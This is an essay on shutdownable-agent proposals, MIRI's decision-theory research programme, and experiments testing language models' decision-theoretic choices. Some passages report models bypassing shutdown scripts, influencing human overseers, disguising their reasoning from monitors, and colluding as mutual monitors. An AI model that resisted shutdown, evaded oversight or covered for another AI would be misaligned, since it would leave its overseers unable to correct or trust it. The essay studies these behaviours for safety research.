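| | Usefulness, conventional reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, conventional reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
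| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the PPO and A2C agents were more useful. They suspect that choosing at random helped keep the networks from memorizing the training grids.

Thorstad objects that the measure gives a full score to an agent that takes the best coin in a short life, even if a longer life would have brought much more. In the first grid, an ideal agent of the new kind averages 2.5 per round, ignoring the small discount for delay, while one that always pressed the delay button would get 3. If the distant coin were worth 300, the averages would be 151 and 300. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues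 accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They reply that an agent following Neutrality+ could still be useful in that sense, but they have not tested this yet.

The researchers tested resistance to oversight with 100 prompts. In each, the language model could influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight but brought a higher expected reward overall, or leave the oversight in place and do better for each possible length of life. The conventionally trained model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new training did so 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but choosing at random would give about 50%. Neutrality+ implies that the model should leave the oversight in place every time, so the test does not show that the model had learned the rule.

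A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 before the new training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, this was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. Both models changed in the direction the theory predicts, but even a 0.23 probability of interfering with shutdown would be unacceptable in a dangerous system.

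### Deferring to a human

Thorstad would have the agent violate a different one of Thornley's conditions. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than not eat it, but when he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. Thornley's agent compares continuing with stopping before anyone has asked it to stop, but a request would give it evidence that continuing is dangerous. An agent that cares about human preferences would also mind having defied a request, so it would no longer be indifferent to interfering with the button. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train this aversion into an agent reliably. Thorstad answers that doing so is necessary only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

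In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the value of such evidence in the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an act and let a human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the act is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

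Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
Do nothing: 0
Let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers because the human will stop it exactly when the act is bad. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it would be if it acted.

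Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. They add that a person forced to choose between options she cannot rank may choose differently on different days. She then looks less rational to the robot than she is, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Developers often train language models on such forced choices, so Benavoli and colleagues think the models should be able to learn that two answers are incomparable.

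The main objection is that the robot must already have the right goal. Thornley and colleagues point out that making an AI aim at its user's utility seems to require solving the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. But people most need an off switch when an AI doesn't have those goals. A robot whose only goal is to make paperclips would learn from a button press that a human is displeased, but this would give it no reason to stop.

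Benavoli and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not depend on uncertainty. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No reward for finishing the task can then outweigh disobedience. But such an agent would presumably abandon any task, however valuable, to reduce the chance of accidental disobedience by one in a billion.

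### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in 2025, turns almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. Hudson begins by letting the agent refuse a shutdown request at no cost. It then has no reason to spend anything on disabling the button. The designers next replace the agent's goal. For each act, the new goal pays at once the value that the agent predicts the act would have had under the old goal if it refused all requests, whether or not it actually refuses. Accepting requests earns a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, the opening example becomes:

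| | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, accept requests | 8 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts the request. Since it receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, it has no future reward to protect by staying on.

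Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and loses no performance before the first request to change it. The proof assumes that preserving the old goal is not part of that goal, and that an act has the same effects whichever goal leads the agent to choose it. The guarantee covers only requests sent through channels the designers have specified. Disabling the button must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it would have no reason not to disable it. An extension of the method makes the agent pass corrigibility on to any new agents it builds, which utility indifference does not do.

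In Hudson's experiments, agents trained in the standard way avoided shutdown even in very simple grids, while agents trained with the transformed goal accepted it. Describing the goal in a prompt also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. This is encouraging, but a model that follows a description in its prompt may not have acquired the goal.

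The reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused a request, but an agent that always accepts never finds out. Its experience therefore can't correct wrong predictions about refusing, just as the agent that takes $5 never learns what would have happened if it had taken the $10. The prediction also assumes that the agent keeps running, so the agent undervalues preparing to be shut down, as it does under utility indifference. Hudson would address harm from shutdown through the choice of the agent's original goal.

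### Whether trained models fit the theorems

All these proposals assume that a trained system might resist shutdown for roughly the reason in the opening example. Thorstad examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script between 88% and 95% of the time.

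When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour, and notes that no model in the experiment was about to do any serious harm. But Benavoli and colleagues mention that most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what a user writes. Unclear instructions do not obviously explain this result.

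Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to predict the behaviour of trained agents mathematically. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations the agent met during training. In a new situation, swapping the values of two states in any such function that favours shutdown can produce others that favour staying on. If there are many ways to stay on, most of the functions favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because it implies that learning not to steal garden snakes makes a model no less likely to steal an albino one.

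The theorems also require the agent to have stable preferences. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the usual argument that optimization will produce such agents. A model that resists shutdown under one wording and accepts it under another may have no settled preference about shutdown. Experimenters could test for a stable preference by keeping the wording fixed and varying the value of the task, the chance of a shutdown and how much the agent must give up to prevent it. An agent like the one in the opening example would give up 1.9 to disable the button, but not 2.1.

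## Whether solving these problems helps make AI safe

The theorems about shutdown help only if trained systems resemble the agents in the theorems. The same doubt applies to most of the decision-theory research that MIRI began, and how much it matters depends on the goal of the research. Supporters have wanted to specify an AI's decision procedure, to clear up confusion about what good reasoning is, or to predict how flawed procedures will fail. An objection to one of these goals often doesn't apply to the others.

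### What the research was for

Yudkowsky originally expected the builders of a Friendly AI to write its decision procedure themselves. In a 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), he said he had never had much hope of going to a random AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture than they would if they only wanted something that worked. He thought the easiest route to a general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

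Yudkowsky did not want to prove everything about a Friendly AI. He was happy to include a trained vision system, because it would only supply beliefs about the world. He was much more worried about trained parts that chose actions, especially if those actions included changing the AI's own code, because one mistake in such a change could permanently alter the AI's purpose.

By 2018, MIRI's staff were giving a different reason. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of the institute's public writing, said it worked on decision theory because problems such as counterfactuals and coordination showed large gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". Evolution produced creatures that reason about probabilities without knowing any probability theory, so engineers could perhaps do the same by trial and error. But they would be "flying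 blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the root cause of a fault. Soares similarly said that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but is much easier for someone who knows the law.

Soares and Fallenstein had already used chess to make this point in their research agenda. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the ideal solution to understand what a practical chess program is approximating. On this view, proof-based UDT could be useful even though nobody will ever run it.

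Wei Dai has given a more modest reason. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes him as saying that decision theory helps people understand safety failures "due to flawed decision procedures implemented in or by AI". The research can do this without producing a finished theory. For example, the discovery that two AIs might cover for each other, as two FairBots would, is a warning to anyone who plans to have one AI check another.

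### Systems that nobody derived from a theory

The plan to specify a decision procedure does not fit systems that developers train. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took this objection further, arguing that UDT and logical induction do little to explain AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. He expected them to be just as unhelpful for the first powerful AI systems.

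One reply was that older theories had been very useful for building these programs. Their designers relied on probability theory, game theory and ideas close to CDT, even though the finished networks don't look like any of them. A better theory of agents might become equally useful. Shah agreed this was possible but said that if powerful AI arrived soon, he would be surprised if the theory became useful in time, since researchers would first have to find it, understand it in depth and learn to apply it to machine learning.

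Another reply is that more capable systems will come closer to the ideal, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of bad trades. Shah expected advanced systems to avoid such losses, and thought one could probably describe them as maximizing some utility function. But he did not expect the function to be simple, or the systems to calculate the expected utility of every act. The last point matters for results such as the chicken rule and Troll Bridge, which depend on how a program reaches its choice. Two systems with the same utility function could make the same ordinary choices even if only one of them searched for proofs about itself.

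Shah also had an alternative plan, which was to use the first powerful AI systems to help solve the theoretical problems before building anything much more powerful. He thought these systems would not be far above human ability, and that direct work on machine learning would probably be enough to make them safe. He found it plausible that AI far beyond human ability would require the kind of understanding MIRI sought, but also plausible that it would not.

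Soares and Fallenstein tried to choose problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. If an AI had reasons to deceive its programmers, they could not trust it to design an AI without such reasons. By contrast, a capable automated engineer with poor vision could still improve computer vision, and would have reason to. They also thought that before anyone understood probability theory, it would have been difficult to ask a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim.

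The strength of this reply depends on how well people can check the machine's work. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge using generative AI tools in their research on programs that read each other's code, and they suggest that Lean's automatic checking could provide rewards for training future systems to find proofs. A proof that passes the check is sound whether a person or a machine wrote it. But Lean cannot check whether a definition of logical counterfactuals is the right one, or whether a theorem about trust covers the kind of trust that matters. Shah's plan therefore looks better for finding proofs than for deciding what to prove, and Yudkowsky expected deciding what to prove to be by far the harder part.

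### How much testing can do

The participants in the 2013 conversation disagreed about how much ordinary engineering could do to make AI safe. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in a system's development they can add safety. In his view, building safety in from the beginning needs the least research but requires persuading builders to start again. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked at what level of processing a designer has to start thinking about a system's goals. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision system nobody fully understood, since the AI could probably learn that system's limitations.

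Yudkowsky trusted statistical tests only within the conditions they covered. If a thousand draws from a barrel had all been good, he was willing to trust the next draw from the same barrel. But an AI that becomes much more intelligent, or starts changing its own code, is no longer in the conditions under which it was tested. Soares and Fallenstein give a small real example from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator had instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Testing the design in a simulation without those computers would have missed this possibility.

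Steinhardt answered that robust systems do not depend on a single component. A brain usually keeps working after part of it is removed, so he doubted that a well-built AI would make good decisions 10,000 times and then suddenly do something terrible. Yudkowsky replied that brains are robust mainly to the kinds of disturbance they evolved with, and that people cannot edit their own code. Steinhardt's point is reasonable for accidental damage, but redundancy would not help if all the components shared the same faulty way of choosing. The trading agent, for example, would pay the blackmailer even if every part of it worked perfectly.

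### Four routes from theory to safety

Rice and Manheim found that researchers disagreed about how this work was supposed to reduce risk. They distinguish four arguments for it, two of which rest on the hope for an exact theory.

| Case | What the research has to provide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | It may also help people build dangerous AI sooner |
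| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents, with or without a finished theory | Other research also makes ideas clearer, and may do it better |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | It has to cover systems that nobody designed with the theory in mind |

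An exact theory, in their sense, can support at least two further levels of reasoning. Economists wanted such a theory when they tried to derive inflation and recessions from the preferences of individual buyers and sellers. For AI, one might have to reason from an ideal agent to a practical approximation, then to a trained network, then to the network's behaviour in a new situation. Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be exact enough for this, because small errors at one level can become large at later ones. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a related worry that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which are among the closest existing examples of what MIRI wanted, do not seem to have been much use for real systems. He also thought that a practical AI built to satisfy such a theory might be too expensive to run.

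The prediction case fits modern AI best because it does not require anyone to derive the system from the theory. John Wentworth, who defends it, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Nobody could in practice use quantum mechanics to calculate how a gas behaves particle by particle, but statistical mechanics lets people predict its pressure and temperature without doing so. A similar theory of agents might let someone predict what a network with billions of parameters will pursue. But this case requires more of the theory than any other, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it.

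Dai gave the objection to incidental utility as a reason he stopped his own research on decision theory. An exact account of how to choose well would presumably help people build capable agents as well as safe ones. This danger seems greater for the more ambitious cases. A result that only shows that CDT agents are vulnerable to retro blackmail seems unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful AI.

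Rice and Manheim do not say which side is right, but they find wide agreement that AI safety should have a mixture of approaches. That agreement is a reason for somebody to do this research, but it does not settle how many people should. MIRI's supporters had often made the stronger claim that no other work could succeed without it.

### Whether the theories are exact enough to judge

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who works on decision theory, has said it is unclear what functional, timeless and updateless decision theory are supposed to be. Their supporters have not stated them with the rigour that philosophers expect of causal and evidential decision theory. She was unsure whether they amounted to a rival theory or only to intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

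A MIRI researcher who discussed her remarks online distinguished, much as MacAskill did, between judging acts and judging the procedures that produce them. He wanted to know which decision theory would have good results if he built an agent that used it. Another participant, who was sympathetic to CDT, agreed that this question was separate from what makes an act rational, since building an AI that takes both of Newcomb's boxes is irrational by CDT's own standard. He did not think any of the several other CDT supporters he knew wanted AI systems to follow it consistently.

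Bensinger thought this separated the questions too sharply. A calculator and a brain add numbers by different methods, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for both, and he thought the same should be true of good decisions. If people could copy human minds into computers, someone who believed in CDT could face a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of themselves, and the dispute would matter to them too.

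This explains why the two groups misunderstand each other, but it doesn't answer Greaves's complaint. Someone building an AI needs a more exact theory than a philosopher who is comparing verdicts, and FDT still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals. Her complaint is less fair to some related work. Logical induction and the bounded version of Löb's theorem are exact enough for others to check and extend, but neither specifies what an agent should do.

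### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was becoming a major funder of AI safety, carried out an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research. It considered five papers or results that MIRI had chosen as among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah) took part, along with eight outsiders: seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was meant to make AI safer.

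The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers mostly did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI, and their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

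There are reasons to be careful with this verdict. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty and the other was about a system that reasons about computations like its own, so the reviewers did not assess UDT or the research on blackmail. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made much progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If that is right, their reaction is weak evidence either way. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

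Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after declining to give it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own judgment, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning an AI's values with human ones when few others paid attention to it. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

The fifth result was an unpublished version of logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen. A year later, a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed the finished work very favourably. That review was the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. It had become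 more confident only that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had changed its strategy before. Its founders originally wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. MIRI says that from 2013 it focused on agent foundations, its name for research on decision theory and related problems. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research that involved more engineering, while agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed".

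In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problems before AI became more intelligent than people. When MIRI polled its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away. The leaders thought seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems was more promising, though still unlikely to succeed.

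The agent foundations team left MIRI in the middle of the following year. According to MIRI (2024), its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. Bensinger explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in this particular research to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. A reader asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI would give up research that people could do during the halt. MIRI's main objection to all technical work was that time was too short, and a halt would give researchers more time. Bensinger's answer implies that MIRI's leaders doubted this research even with more time.

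MIRI still did some research on alignment, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team who was replying online to Roko, a writer who follows the field.

### Who does the work now

The members of MIRI's team continued as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had set up a page where readers could fund his research. Several former members applied for money through a new network, AFFINE, which received only a small amount. Demski still published *Understanding Trust* with two colleagues in 2025, and he has supervised research through the training programme MATS.

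Some of the work has moved to universities. Duclaux and most of his colleagues are at ETH Zürich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and a research group called EuroSafeAI. Their motivation is close to Dai's, since they want to know when AI systems meant to monitor each other will collude. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who study games between programs written by language models, are at the University of Washington.

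A newer organization, Resolution, has tried to recruit people for agent foundations. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that it offered him a senior research post in the field but later withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. Ngo also funds such work himself. Writing as ricraz, he says he has become more sceptical of conferences in general but is less worried about those on agent foundations. Private grants like his can keep a few people working, but a permanent institute would support a long mathematical programme much more securely.

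### Learning from reward

One way to test whether the theories apply to trained systems is to study how training shapes the systems' behavior in Newcomblike problems. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues did this mathematically for a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each act from past rewards and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In their analysis, the rewards can depend on both the act the learner takes and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

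They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is the best one for an agent that already has that policy. Suppose the learner plays Newcomb's problem many times and takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p but cannot foresee each random choice, so it fills the box with probability p.

As in CDT's calculation, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. The learner therefore takes both boxes increasingly often, the predictor fills the $1,000,000 box less and less often, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round. Always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000 a round, but it could not settle on that, because whenever it experimented with taking both it would get $1,001,000.

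Although nobody programmed this learner to follow CDT, it reaches CDT's answer because it compares acts while its policy, and so the forecast, stays almost the same. If the predictor could foresee each random choice, the learner would get $1,000,000 whenever it took one box and $1,000 whenever it took both, so it would learn to take one. What it learns therefore depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some problems the learner normally cannot converge to it and so never settles on a policy.

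A similar effect may occur in a large language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to favour CDT more after reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. If the copies choose independently and training rewards each copy only for its own payoff, defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. Training then strengthens defection, although both copies would do better if both cooperated.

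The change also showed in what the model said about decision theory, not only in its moves in the game. When told that Less Wrong users typically favour one box, the trained model called them "wannabe rationalists", so it may have become slightly ruder about the site, though this did not seem to generalize. The researchers want to measure the effect in more realistic settings and look for ways to prevent it. Developers who train many copies of a model together could unintentionally change its attitude to cooperating with itself. Bell's analysis helps explain why, which is probably the clearest practical use for the theory so far.

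### What language models say they would do

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for language models, divided into capability questions and attitude questions. Capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have a correct answer. Attitude questions are about what the model itself would do, and experts disagree about the answer. DTBench, a benchmark from a team at Redwood Research, makes the same distinction. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, and Oesterheld wrote most of them.

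The 2024 study found that models with higher scores on the capability questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. One possible explanation was that all the models leaned equally towards EDT and the weaker ones made more mistakes in applying it. To test this, the researchers looked at groups of questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still helped predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario. This makes that explanation less likely, but it does not show that the more capable models had worked out that EDT was right, since they may also have been trained differently.

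Informal tests of newer models have given much more uniform answers. In the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), jacktlab gave Newcomb's problem to a range of models, and all of them chose one box. Mistral Small at first replied that it had no beliefs or preferences, but it chose one box when told to pick. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes.

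None of the models' answers mentioned FDT or UDT. Qwen3's answer included the claim that the predictor's reliability supported EDT. A reader pointed out that some of the answers called the predictor "Omega", the usual name on Less Wrong but not among philosophers. The models may therefore take one box partly because their training data included many arguments from one-boxers.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added other problems. The models take one box, and they smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They are also "thirders" about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory between wakings. Thirders hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. Neither CDT nor plain EDT recommends both taking one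 box and smoking, but many people find that combination intuitive, so a model could have learned it without applying any theory.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can also be used to try out programs that read each other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first checks whether the models can understand such programs. It uses 239 human-written strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model is given the code of one strategy and must predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

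The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. In case it was recognizing famous strategies by name, the researchers also removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, and its accuracy fell only to 84%. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small went from 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 80%. The models had more trouble predicting programs that made random choices.

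This is impressive given that nobody simplified the code for the test, and stronger models have appeared since. But the task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent in the test always cooperates and does not read anyone's code. A reader that is wrong about one program in six could also easily cooperate with a program that will defect against it, which FairBot never does.

In the second part of the study, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code before a ten-round match. The models then saw the code and the results, and could write new programs for the next match. Each run had ten matches. Some models were told only to maximize their payoff, others were also told to avoid deception, and a third group was told to deceive where it helped.

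The models wrote different programs depending on their instructions. Those told to avoid deception mostly added defences against exploitation and were the most likely to imitate their opponents. Those told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, in which a program appears about to do one thing but does another. But they did not earn much more than their opponents. This was true both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid, for which the models could not simply copy a well-known strategy.

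The study cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other did not learn to cooperate. Language models may do better because they can read a program and reason about it before playing, instead of learning only from its moves. Having a large model write a short program also avoids the difficulty of proving anything about the model's weights, because people can read, test and sometimes verify the program. Two companies whose AI systems are negotiating could exchange these programs instead of the models.

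Someone who reads the program learns how it will respond to each opponent, but not why the model wrote it or what the model will write next time.

### Telling one decision procedure from another

A single choice reveals little about the procedure behind it, because different theories often agree. Several cases together can separate them.

| | CDT | EDT without the tickle defence | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
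| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Blackmail about a scandal | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once safely in town | Keep the $100 | Keep the $100 | Pay |

If a model's answers all matched one column, it would be behaving as that theory recommends in those four cases. But the cases are famous, and the answers may have been in its training data. A better test would change the numbers. With $970,000 in the transparent box, an EDT agent takes one box if the predictor is right 99% of the time. At 98%, it expects $10,000 more from taking both, so it should switch. A model that had only learned to answer "one box" would not switch, and a CDT agent would take both boxes at either accuracy.

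Passing that test would show that the model's answers follow a formula, but not that the model uses the formula when it acts. A chatbot that explains why it should cooperate with its copy might still defect when it is working for a customer and the copy is working for a competitor. Experiments in which models play against similar models test behavior more directly, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that signs of similarity can lead them to cooperate. Even then, a model could cooperate because it thinks its choice is evidence about the other's, because it has learned that cooperation is polite, or because it has noticed that it is in an experiment.

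Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by varying one thing at a time. If a model cooperates because its choice is evidence of the other player's choice, it should cooperate less when it learns that the other player is a different model that reasons differently. If it is only being polite, that information should make little difference. A developer who wants to know whether two copies would cover for each other as monitors would have to test them in that role, since a model might treat a copy's misconduct quite differently from a move in a game.
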